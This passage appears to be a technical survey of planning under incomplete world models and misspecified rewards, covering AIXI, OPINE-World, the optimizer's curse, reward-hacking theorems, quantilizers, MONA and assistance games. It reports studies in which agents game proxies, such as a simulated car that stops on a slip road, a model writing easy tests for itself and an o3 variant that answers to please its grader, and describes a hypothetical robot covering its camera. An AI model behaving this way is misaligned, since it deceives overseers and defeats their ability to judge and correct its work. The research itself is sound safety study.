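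That gap makes AIXI sensitive to its prior. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in 2015 that a bad choice of language can make the agent behave badly. For any computable policy, there is a language that makes AIXI follow that policy for as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so. Such a language gives most of the weight to worlds that behave normally while the agent follows the policy, but never give it any reward again once it deviates. An agent with this prior never deviates, so a workshop robot could sit in a corner for years without finding out that moving wouldn't end its rewards.

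Nobody would choose such a contrived language in practice, but there is no agreed definition of a natural one, so AIXI is optimal only relative to its prior. Leike and colleagues proved in 2016 that an agent can do better by exploring differently. It repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and acts on it for a while. Its expected performance eventually approaches the best achievable from whatever situation it is in by then, but that situation may be a trap its experiments led it into.

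*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) raises a different objection. AIXI is like a video game player, who is outside the game world and affects it only through the controls. A real agent is part of its world, and the world can damage or change the agent. AIXI also needs infinite computing power, so none of the programs it uses as hypotheses can simulate a world that contains AIXI. If AIXI existed, the true world would be missing from its hypotheses.

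A finite robot also can't store a complete model of a world that includes its own computer, so it loses any guarantee that requires the true model to be among those it considers. The missing variable could even describe the robot itself, such as whether its motor throws sparks near a flammable solvent.

In 2016, Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein made some formal progress by constructing a class of environments that includes the agents reasoning about that class. They used an idealised oracle that answers some self-referential questions at random. This lets equally powerful agents model one another, but it doesn't deal with limited computing power or physical damage. Earlier, in 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues had built a scaled-down AIXI that learned a simplified version of Pac-Man. To make it run, they restricted its hypotheses to a simple family of predictors, which brings back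 the original problem that the model may lack the relevant variables.

### A world larger than the agent

The big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton put forward in 2024, implies that faster computers won't solve this problem. It holds that in many problems the world is far larger than the agent, so the agent can't observe the world's full state or store the best action for every situation. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recounts one of their reasons for expecting this to last, which is that more computing power also lets us sense the world in finer detail. *The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes a setting in which an agent faces such limits whatever its capacity, because it is part of its environment. An agent in a big world has to keep choosing what to remember and forget, and can't settle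 on one finished model.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with the platonic representation hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), the idea that different models converge on the same representation of reality as they grow. If the hypothesis is right, an agent trained in sufficiently varied simulations might handle the real world without further learning.

Each of the two hypotheses may be right about a different kind of knowledge. Large models may well converge on general facts, such as that oily rags can heat up on their own. But a robot can't learn from earlier training which bin the owner threw the rags into this morning. This suggests that a pretrained model could propose which variables might be missing, and the robot could check them on the spot.

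### A robot that tests its guesses

*Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang et al., 2026) describes HUME, a planning system for household robots. HUME starts with a map of the furniture and rules for actions such as picking up and opening. When the owner asks for a heated chicken burger on the coffee table, a language model turns the request into a logical goal, and HUME lists whatever the goal mentions that its own model lacks.

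The language model then proposes hypotheses to fill the gaps, such as that there is a burger in the fridge, that it is chicken, and that the microwave can make it hot. Most come with a condition for checking them, such as holding the burger up to the camera. A conventional planner searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total penalty that reaches the goal and includes the necessary checks. Handling an object before checking the hypothesis about it carries a penalty of 10 instead of 1, which encourages early checking.

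As the robot carries out the plan, object detectors and a vision-language model check each hypothesis against the camera images. The system adds confirmed facts to its model. When a check fails, it records the failure, requests a new hypothesis and plans again. In one demonstration, a robot had to set a microwave to defrost for 40 seconds. Its hypothesis was that pressing a button added 10 seconds, but the display rose by 5, so it corrected the rule and set the right time.

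Xiao and colleagues compared three approaches: planning with the original model, adding guesses to the model as facts, and adding them as hypotheses to check. They tried each approach with a conventional planner and with a language model as the planner. The first test was a block-stacking world with three to eight machines that heat, wet or clean blocks, half of them unlabelled. The second used eight tasks in five simulated houses, which averaged 52 objects and 34 locations. Each task was run three times in each house, for a total of 120 runs per planner. The third used a real robot on five tasks, with three trials each.

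In the block world, planners that kept the original model consistently failed. Treating guesses as uncertain worked better than treating them as facts in all three tests. For example, in a task that called for a remote control with a red button, a robot that treats its guesses as facts may put away the first remote it finds, which has no red button. However, the evidence from the real robot is thin, with 15 runs per planner. The researchers also retried failed movements until they succeeded, to test only the planning.

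HUME also relies on the instruction naming the missing concepts. When an owner asks for a zero-sugar drink, the request supplies the variable "zero-sugar", and the robot only has to find out which can it applies to. But a request to throw away some rags doesn't mention fire, so nothing prompts HUME to form a hypothesis about it.

The planner is also optimistic, planning as if every check will succeed and dealing with failures when they happen. This can lead to model exploitation, because the planner favours whichever guesses make the goal look easy to reach. That does little harm as long as a failed check is no worse than pressing the wrong light switch.

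### Finding the variable that explains a mistake

OPINE-World looks for missing variables in its own record of what happened. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without stated rules or goals. The system sees only pixels and rewards. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes a Python program that serves as the world model, and keeps notes in ordinary language on ideas that are still too vague to program. The loop has four steps:

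1. After each action, the system converts the screen into a list of objects, with a type and properties for each, and stores what changed.
2. It updates a table that counts how each type of object responded to each action in each context.
3. It compares the result with the program's prediction. A mismatch stops the current plan. After at most a few more moves to collect evidence, the language model revises the program, including its object types if necessary, until it reproduces every recorded change.
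4. If the program fits the record, the system either plans towards a reward or tries actions whose effects the table marks as uncertain.

The table is what exposes a missing variable. Suppose the player's piece has tried to move right ten times, and it moved six times and stayed put four times. The games involve no chance, so mixed results mean that the model is overlooking something. The system estimates the probability of each effect e and measures how mixed the results are:

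$$\hat q(e) = \frac{1 + C(e)}{m + n},\qquad \eta = \frac{H(\hat q)}{\log m}$$

C(e) is the number of times the effect occurred, n is the number of attempts, m is the number of different effects, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With m = 2, the estimates are 7/12 and 5/12, so η is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1.

The language model proposes a new variable, whether there is a wall to the right. This variable splits the ten attempts into six without a wall, which all succeeded, and four with a wall, which all failed. The average η falls to 0.59. The system accepts a variable of this kind if it lowers η by at least 0.05 and produces at least one group of three or more attempts with nearly uniform results.

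On the benchmark's 25 public games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% alone and 78.4% with OPINE-World. The score measures how efficiently a system completes levels compared with people.

| System | Score (%) | Levels completed, of 183 | Games completed, of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPINE-World | 78.4 | 160 | 20 |
| OPINE-World without the table of effects | 58.2 | 126 | 12 |
| Best of the four comparison systems | 63.7 | 146 | 14 |

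Without the table, the system often repeated familiar moves without trying the interaction it needed to finish a level. With a limit of 400 actions per game, the full system scored 66.0%, the version without the table scored 53.0%, and a version that instead explored at random 10% of the time scored 39.5%. This is strong evidence that looking for unexplained differences is a good way to explore such games. But a single game can use up to two billion tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes).

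Courtis and colleagues point out that the method assumes a world without chance. In a workshop, mixed results might come from a missing variable or from randomness, and the counts alone can't distinguish them. The table also can't reveal a variable that has not yet made a difference. Once the system has an explanation for an effect, it scores the remaining uncertainty as 1 − s/(n+1), where s is the number of times the most common result occurred in n trials. A robot using this score would have an uncertainty of 0.1 after binning oily rags nine times without a fire, and 0.01 after 99 times. It would then turn its attention elsewhere while the heap grew. In a game, the surprise that exposes a missing variable usually wastes a few moves, but in the workshop it could be a fire.

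### What happens to the goal

A planner that changes its model also has to restate its goal, because the goal refers to things in the old model. OPINE-World restates its current guess about the goal as a yes-or-no condition on the objects it now recognises, such as every square having the right colour. It keeps only conditions that agree with the rewards received so far. A badly restated goal soon shows up because the game reports when a level is complete, a signal the planner would not get in a workshop.

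Karni and Vierø's theory assumes that the agent ranks gambles over the old consequences just as it did before the discovery. This is reasonable if the old consequences keep their meaning, but a new variable can reveal that one consequence was really two. For example, the robot used to treat "rags in the bin, workshop tidy" as a single outcome with a single utility, but that outcome covers both a cold bin and a smouldering one. The robot can't work out from the old utility how much worse the smouldering bin is.

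Learning new variables can make the goal ambiguous. Suppose the owner said to keep all solvent in the metal cabinet, and the robot's model had one relevant variable, whether a can contains solvent. The robot then learns about vapours and drying oils. "Solvent" might now mean liquid solvent in a container, in which case the rags can stay where they are. It might also mean anything that gives off flammable vapour, which would require the robot to put a freshly varnished chair in the cabinet. Both readings give the same result for every can in the old model, so the old goal provides no reason to prefer either.

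Peter de Blanc named this problem an ontological crisis in 2011. One remedy de Blanc explored is to match the states of the new model with those of the old one so that actions have similar effects in both, and then to value each new state like its old counterpart. But a match that preserves predictions may not preserve what the owner cared about. The robot could ask which interpretation the owner meant if it still has both, but an automatic translation that keeps only the best match would have discarded the other.

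## Rewards that are specified wrongly

A robot that can perfectly predict the results of its actions can still choose a terrible plan if its reward measures the wrong thing. The reward an agent receives is called its proxy reward because it stands in for what the designers want. In the workshop, the proxy might be a program's tidiness rating of photographs, while the true reward is the owner's verdict after looking in every cupboard. A flaw in the proxy that is harmless when the robot compares ten plans may ruin the result when it compares ten thousand.

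### The optimizer's curse

Random errors in the scoring make a planner overrate the plan it picks, just as random errors in a world model do. If every plan is truly worth 0 and the errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest score averages about 1.5 among 10 plans and about 3.2 among 1,000. Searching the extra plans therefore raises the top score by about 1.7 without improving the actual result. Smith and Winkler studied this effect in business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

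When plans differ in true value, picking the highest score does help. If the true values also have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans has a score of about 4.6 and a true value of about 2.3. The plan is good, but half of its score is luck. Luck matters less when one plan is clearly better than the rest. Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* replaces some wrong figures for the size of the disappointment but confirms that it shrinks as the true values move further apart.

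Their remedy, which Smith and Winkler describe as "disciplined skepticism", is to use Bayes' rule to pull each score towards the average:

$$\hat v = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(x-m)$$

Here x is the plan's score, m is the average worth of all plans, τ is the standard deviation of their true worths, and σ is the standard deviation of the error. In the example, τ and σ are both 1, so the formula halves the score of 4.6 and gives the correct estimate of 2.3. The formula can also change which plan ranks first. If plan A scores 3 with a σ of 1, and plan B scores 4 with a σ of 2, the estimates are 1.5 for A and 0.8 for B, so the planner should choose A.

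The formula assumes that errors average out to zero for every kind of plan. Now suppose one plan in a thousand throws everything into a skip. The tidiness program gives each of these plans a score of 8, but its true value is −10. All other plans are as before.

| Plans compared | Chance that at least one fools the scorer | Average score of the chosen plan | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.2 | 1.0 |
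| 100 | 10% | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.7 | −5.5 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 8.0 | −10.0 |

The score keeps rising while the true worth collapses. Halving every score doesn't help, because the skip still has the highest estimate, at 4. Bayes' rule would work if the planner's assumptions about errors allowed for plans that fool the scorer. A score above 8 would then be a strong warning, because only about one ordinary plan in 130 million scores that high. But a designer who knew about the skip would probably have fixed the reward.

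### When two rewards rank policies differently

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Joar Skalse and colleagues studied whether a proxy could be good enough to be safe however hard an agent optimized it. They call two rewards hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, the same condition that makes two world models exploitable. For a true reward and a proxy, this means that some switch from one policy to another raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. Suppose the true reward is +1 for each tool on its hook and −50 for each spill, and the proxy is the same except that each spill is −40. Switching to a hurried routine that hangs up 45 more tools but causes one more spill raises the proxy return by 5 and lowers the true return by 5.

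Skalse and colleagues proved that, as with world models, if the set of policies contains an open subset, it almost always includes pairs of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. The only exceptions are when the two rewards rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted, and the rewards are the weights. Outside the exceptions, the two sets of weights differ enough that some small shift in these visit counts raises one sum and lowers the other. Restricting the agent to policies that do well by the proxy doesn't eliminate such pairs.

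The theorem has an exception for finite lists of policies. Suppose the robot can only choose between three cleaning routines, whose true returns are 3, 2 and 1. A proxy that gives them returns of 3, 2 and 2 ignores the difference between the last two but doesn't reverse the order of any pair. Skalse and colleagues show that such a proxy exists by gradually changing the true reward into its opposite. Two routines must become equal before they swap places, and the proxy is the reward at the first such tie.

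*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this exception. The argument fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line. For example, suppose that every morning the robot either sweeps or sorts screws, and its three policies sweep on 0%, 50% and 100% of mornings. Any reward favours more sweeping, favours less sweeping or rates all three policies equally. As a reward is changed into its opposite, the first tie is therefore between all three policies, and a reward that ties them all is useless as a proxy. The correction is minor because most lists of policies don't have this structure.

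The exception offers little practical protection. A safe proxy of this kind can only ignore differences between routines, and if it rates the best and worst routines equally, it must rate everything between them the same. It also has to be safe for the whole list of routines, and an open-ended environment has no complete list.

Like its counterpart for world models, the theorem counts reversals of any size, so it doesn't show how often hacking happens or how much it reduces the true return. If the proxy is wrong by at most 0.01 at every step and the effective horizon is 100 steps, each policy's return is off by at most 1, so the policy that is best by the proxy has a true return at most 2 below the best policy's. Disasters require a large error, such as the tidiness program's rating of an empty workshop, and an optimizer strong enough to reach the situation where it occurs.

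### Abrupt failures in simulated traffic

In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt measured how the damage from a faulty reward depends on an agent's abilities. They gave agents faulty rewards in an Atari game and in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood sugar control. They varied the size of the agents' networks, their training time and the precision of their actions and observations. More capable agents often scored higher on the faulty reward and lower on the true one.

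In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a busy motorway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road, because merging slowed down the more numerous cars on the motorway. Stopping raised the average speed, but the car never arrived. The change from merging to stopping was abrupt, as in the table above, where 100 plans still give a good result and 1,000 give a terrible one. Tests on weaker agents would therefore have given little warning. The agents were small by current standards, and the researchers picked the faulty rewards themselves, so the experiments show that sudden failures can happen, but not how common they are.

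### Language models that side with their grader

Companies now use reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks that a program or another model grades. A model trained this way may learn to do the task, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking, which a model can do without considering the grader, for example by skipping difficult software tests out of habit. A reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behavior. In one test, a model was asked for a random odd number. It found a stray block of data suggesting that a grader rewarded even numbers, and it answered 4.

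To measure the habit, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks in which graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of writing loops in Python), while the model's developer prefers ordinary loops. They trained a second copy on the reverse, then compared how often the two used comprehensions. If the first copy uses them 80% of the time and the second 30%, the "grader gap" is 50 percentage points. The design needs the developer's opposing preference because a model might otherwise treat the grader's preference as evidence of what its user wants.

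The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run, without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour trended upward over the run. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and the developer, the gaps stayed small. The late version's honesty also depended much more than the early version's on the instilled belief about what the grader rewarded. This held in two tests. One measured whether the model kept a promise it had to make to a supervisor, not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete the task. The other was about falsifying regulatory reports.

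As a check, they measured an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a second model, on which the same kind of training had less effect. The measure therefore seems to track the habit, but because even the unmodified model had a gap of 33 points, changes in the gap are more informative than its size.

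This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking, but the main result comes from one training run. It is also hard to predict how such models behave in ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that frequently reason about oversight respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One would expect the opposite from a model that behaves well only for the grader. Part of the difference seems to come from what a model thinks a test is measuring.

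### Why varied training may favour seeking reward

A habit can spread in training even if no reward targets it. Suppose 10% of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader, and these earn 0.7 on average, while the others earn 0.5. If training makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to its reward, the share rises to 0.07/(0.07 + 0.45), or 13.5%, after one round and 17.9% after two. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such changes with the Price equation, which George Price devised to describe how gene frequencies change under natural selection:

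$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

Here z is 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for one without it, w is the answer's reward, and the bars stand for averages. In the example, the covariance is 0.018 and the average reward is 0.52, which gives the rise of 3.5 percentage points.

However, the advantage may not last. As the model learns tricks specific to a task, answers that ignore the grader may come to earn just as much reward, and selection for reward-seeking then stops. *Physics of RL*, an essay that presents a simple mathematical model of this competition, explains why the variety of tasks could determine the outcome. A trick for one task helps little with others, whereas practice at guessing what a grader will reward may help with all of them. For instance, if each lesson about graders carries over to every other task at a tenth of its strength, training on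 101 tasks makes reward-seeking grow up to 11 times as fast as training on one. In the essay's simulations, enough variety makes reward-seeking prevail even if it is very rare at first, provided that it earns more reward on average and carries over at least as well as the task-specific skills.

The essay contains no experiments on real models and lists several unrealistic assumptions, including that getting better at a task directly doesn't also help a model that reasons about its grader. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and tested it on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking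 reward.

If this holds for the largest training runs, the varied training that agents need for open-ended environments might also teach them to please whoever is grading. MuZero's poor results after only 10 training levels suggest that agents cope badly with unfamiliar situations without that variety.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Optimizing less can limit the damage from a bad reward. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which starts from a trusted source of plans, such as a model that imitates the workshop's owner. It ranks these plans by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q, so a 5% quantilizer picks from the top 5%.

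This limits every kind of harm, including kinds nobody thought of. The quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to choose any given plan as the trusted source is to suggest it, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times as large. If the source suggests the skip once in a thousand plans, a 5% quantilizer chooses it at most 2% of the time. Using the worths in the table, its choices average about 1.2. A 1% quantilizer chooses the skip 10% of the time and averages 0.7, and a 0.1% quantilizer always chooses it. The best q therefore depends on how common such plans are, which the designer usually doesn't know.

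The guarantee also weakens quickly when the agent quantilizes each step separately. With q = 10%, ten steps could multiply the probability of a harmful sequence by 10^10. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this, but a trusted source may almost never produce a good long plan. Ryan Carey tested quantilization in 2019 on two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game, all with faulty rewards, and it did better than the alternatives. This is little evidence, and a quantilizer still makes all the same ordinary mistakes as the source it imitates.

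Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, base a similar limit on a different definition of reward hacking. They assume that the proxy and the true reward are correlated over the situations that a trusted policy encounters. Hacking means that optimizing this proxy gives a worse true return than the trusted policy had. Unlike Skalse and colleagues' definition, this one ignores reversals that still leave the agent better off than before. They also prove a lower limit on the true improvement, which one can write as

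$$\Delta_{true} \ge r\,\Delta_{proxy} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2},\qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu(s,a)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1$$

The two Δs are the gains in average reward per step over the trusted policy, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation. μ(s, a) is the share of discounted time that the new policy spends taking action a in state s, and μ₀(s, a) is the trusted policy's share. With r = 0.9, a proxy gain of 0.8 and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least 0.28. If the agent raises the proxy gain to 2 but χ² rises to 25, this lower bound falls to −0.38, so the new policy may earn less true reward than the trusted one.

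The χ² term grows very fast when an agent spends time where the trusted policy rarely goes. A robot that spends 10% of its time at the skip, compared with the owner's 0.1%, adds 0.1²/0.001 = 10 to the sum. Developers of language models more often penalise changes in the probabilities of single actions, which can miss the problem. The robot is penalised once for the unusual action of unplugging the camera, but it does everything afterwards in a workshop without a working camera.

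Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalising χ² prevented hacking better than penalising action probabilities in four realistic settings, including the fine-tuning of a language model. The method needs a trusted policy that is already decent and an extra network to estimate how the two policies' visits differ. Choosing the right penalty strength also requires knowing r, which is hard to measure without the true reward. The method would penalise a radically better way to run the workshop just as it penalises the skip, because the owner has tried neither.

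### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Some hacks take several steps, each of which looks harmless. Suppose a robot first hangs a coat over the camera and later sweeps the rubbish under the bench. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces hanging up the coat, because a high score follows it. In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a method that removes this connection, called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). It changes what training maximises at each step:

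$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + a_t$$

Here r_t is the immediate reward, and a_t is an overseer's judgement, made without waiting for the outcome, of how useful the action will be later. The robot can still learn to clear the bench before repairing a chair, because the overseer sees why that helps. The robot has no incentive to cover the camera unless the overseer thinks that is a good idea.

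Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and its reward depended on passing its own tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were too easy. MONA prevented this because approval for the first step depended on the quality of the tests, and that step got no credit if the program later passed them. The second setting was a review of loan applications, in which an early step could pass hidden information to a later one. In the third, an agent in a simple grid world could block a camera in order to push extra boxes into a hole. MONA avoided the multi-step hacks in these settings too, even though the researchers gave the overseer no way to detect them.

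MONA doesn't prevent hacks that work in a single step, and an agent can still learn to exploit mistakes in the overseer's judgement. If the overseer bases its approval on how the agent's actions turned out, the incentive for multi-step hacks can return. The main drawback is that the agent's long-term plans can be only about as good as the overseer's foresight. AlphaZero learned moves whose value became clear only many moves later. A version trained with MONA would learn such a move only if its overseer already recognised it as good.

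## Planning when several rewards could be the right one

Quantilizers, χ² penalties and MONA all limit the damage an agent can do with a single faulty reward. An agent can also treat the reward as unknown, assign a probability to each of several candidates, and plan using all of them. Suppose the owner asks the robot to clear the bench, which holds a heap of old chair parts. The owner probably regards them as rubbish, but there is a 5% chance that the owner treasures them. Whether this uncertainty affects the robot's behaviour depends on how the robot plans.

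### When doubt about the reward changes nothing

Suppose the robot can't learn anything more about which reward is correct and wants the highest expected return. Its value for a policy π is then

$$\mathbb{E}_R\Bigl[\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]\Bigr] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t \bar R(s_t,a_t)\Bigr],\qquad \bar R(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_R\bigl[R(s,a)\bigr]$$

The left side averages the expected return over all candidate rewards R. What happens in the workshop depends on the robot's actions and not on which candidate is correct, so the two averages can be taken in either order. The right side is the expected return for one reward, R̄, the average of the candidates. The robot therefore behaves exactly as it would if it were certain that R̄ was the correct reward.

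Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, point out that this well-known result assumes that the agent can't learn more about its reward. It also assumes that the agent is neutral to risk, caring only about the average reward. Uncertainty about the reward can change behaviour only if the agent can learn more about it or is cautious.

The chair parts illustrate both cases. Plan A is to throw them away, which is worth 10 if they are rubbish and −100 if the owner treasures them. Plan B is to tidy around them, which is worth 2 either way. Asking the owner lowers the reward by 1, for the interruption, and reveals whether the parts are rubbish or treasured.

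| Planner | Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Averages the rewards, can't ask | A | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 |
| Assumes the worst reward, can't ask | B | 2 |
| Averages the rewards, can ask | Asks, then picks A or B | 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 − 1 = 8.6 |

Asking helps because the robot can then choose a different plan for each reward. The answer raises the averaging planner's expected reward by 5.1, so the planner would ask if the penalty for asking were below that. If the penalty is 1 and the owner treasures the parts with probability p, throwing them away has an expected reward of 10 − 110p, and asking has an expected reward of 9 − 8p. Asking is then the best choice when p is between about 1% and 87.5%.

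Caution and learning can also conflict. A planner that considers only the worst case wouldn't ask even if it could, because the worst answer would still leave it with plan B, and asking would reduce its total reward from 2 to 1.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the same calculation to assistants that can either act or ask. A language model proposes several questions based on the assistant's current belief. For each question, the assistant estimates the reward it could expect from acting on the answer, subtracts the penalties, and compares the best question with acting at once. It also counts the information it might gain by acting, since the user may correct a wrong action.

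### Treating a written reward as evidence

To be cautious, a robot needs to know which parts of its reward to doubt. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) work this out by treating the written reward as evidence about the intended one, given the situation the designer had in mind. In their example, a robot has to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. Its designer thinks only of maps with dirt, grass and targets, so the reward doesn't account for lava.

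Each reward is a list of weights w, one for each feature of the terrain. The method assumes that a designer who wants w* is more likely to write a reward w̃ if it produces good behaviour in the training map:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\bigl(\beta\, w^{*}\!\cdot\tilde\phi\bigr)$$

Here φ̃ is the average amount of each feature the robot encounters when it follows w̃ in the training map. The product w*·φ̃ is the true value of that behaviour, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible intended reward.

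Suppose two possible intended rewards are identical except that one heavily penalises lava. The training map contains no lava, so the designer would be equally likely to write the same reward under either. If the robot considered the two equally probable before seeing the written reward, it still does afterwards. The written reward gives the robot a lot of information about the value of grass, which the designer saw in training, but none about the value of lava.

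The exact calculation takes a lot of computation because it requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. One approximation replaces the written reward with the behaviour it produces in training, and treats that behaviour as β demonstrations by the designer.

An averaging planner would waste this information, so the robot samples a set W of likely rewards and plans for the worst one at each step:

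$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \sum_{s\in\xi}\ \min_{w\in W}\ w\cdot\phi(s)$$

ξ is a route and φ(s) lists the features of square s. If even one sampled reward penalises lava, the robot looks for a way around it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this kind of cautious planning in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, while the test maps were 5% lava. The cautious robot entered lava much less often than one that followed the written reward literally. In another test, two sensors agreed during training, but some new squares looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The literal robot went to these squares, while the cautious one chose a target that both sensors recognised.

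A harder version had no lava indicator, only 50 raw measurements for each square. The method still worked well when the reward depended directly on these measurements. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target and the written reward depended on the labels. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could label lava as a target. The cautious robot's inference was harder because it had to explain behaviour based on the labels using rewards that depended directly on the measurements.

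Worst-case planning also needs a common zero point for the candidate rewards. Adding 200 to the value of every plan in the case where the owner treasures the chair parts doesn't change which plan is better in that case. But plan A is then worth either 10 or 100 and plan B is worth either 2 or 202, so the worst-case planner switches from B to A. An averaging planner's choice stays the same because both plans gain the same amount. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several zero points and got the best results with the average features of the training behaviour. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

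They also acknowledge that their robot avoids unfamiliar things even when they are good, so it treats a pot of gold it has never seen much like lava. They suggest asking the designer about unfamiliar features. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, combines the two approaches in a robot that plans cautiously while repeatedly asking which of several candidate rewards works best in the environments it has encountered. In simulated grid worlds, the robot adapted quickly to new features, so its caution about them could be temporary.

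### Planning for the k worst of N rewards

Planning for a single worst case can make a robot useless, because in an open-ended environment almost any action is terrible under some imaginable reward. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) uses k-of-N planning, which makes the level of caution adjustable. The planner repeatedly samples N rewards from its belief, finds the k under which its current policy does worst, and improves the policy for those. This is ordinary averaging when k equals N, and close to worst-case planning when k is 1 and N is large.

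When N is large and k is half of N, the planner considers the worst half of the cases. For plan A, this half contains all the cases where the owner treasures the chair parts, so the share of these cases doubles from 5% to 10%. Plan A is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, and the planner chooses B.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues tested whether such a planner could discover a cautious action without anyone labelling it as safe. The agent saw images of handwritten digits and earned a reward of 1 for naming the digit correctly and 0 otherwise. An eleventh action, which they describe as asking for help, always earned 0.25. They trained 2,000 neural networks to predict the rewards and treated each network as a sample from the agent's belief. They then showed the agent pictures of clothing instead of digits.

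An agent that relied on a single network almost never asked for help. The most cautious planner, with k = 1 and N = 20, asked for help on 89% of the clothing images when it planned for each image separately, but on only about 2% of familiar digits. It was cautious about clothing because the networks all predicted a reward of 0.25 for asking but gave different predictions for the other ten actions on an image such as a boot. When it instead planned for all the clothing images together, using the one sampled reward that was worst across the whole set, it asked for help on 29% of them.

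In a driving simulation, obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training, but afterwards they also appeared on the road. The more cautious planners drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles.

This kind of caution has to be learned. In a version with slightly noisy rewards, networks trained on only 1% of the digit images hadn't learned that asking for help always brings a small reward, and a more cautious setting no longer made the agent ask more often. The method also assumes that the agent knows exactly what its actions lead to, and the implementation was limited to small problems. The eleventh action, called asking for help, gives the agent a fixed reward but doesn't tell it what it should have done.

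### Games in which only the person knows the reward

An assistance game is a game in which a person and a machine share one reward that only the person knows at the start. Alan Fern and colleagues developed an early version, called the hidden-goal MDP. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the two-player version. Both players try to maximise

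$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Bigr]$$

where π_H and π_R are the policies of the person and the robot, a^H and a^R are their actions, and θ is the goal. The person's policy can depend on θ, but the robot's can depend only on what it has observed.

If the person's policy is fixed, the robot faces a POMDP in which the hidden part of the state is θ. Each action by the person is an observation, and the robot updates its belief b with Bayes' rule:

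$$b'(\theta)\propto b(\theta)\,\pi_H(a^H\mid s,\theta)$$

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to "safe" meaning safe for the cabinetmaker and safe for a visiting child. It then sees the owner put a chisel in the locked cupboard. If an owner worried about a child would do this 80% of the time and any other owner 20% of the time, the probability that "safe" means safe for the child rises to 80%. A robot that plans with this POMDP can take into account that it will learn more, so the average-reward result doesn't apply. It may leave the other tools where they are until it has seen what the owner does with the next one.

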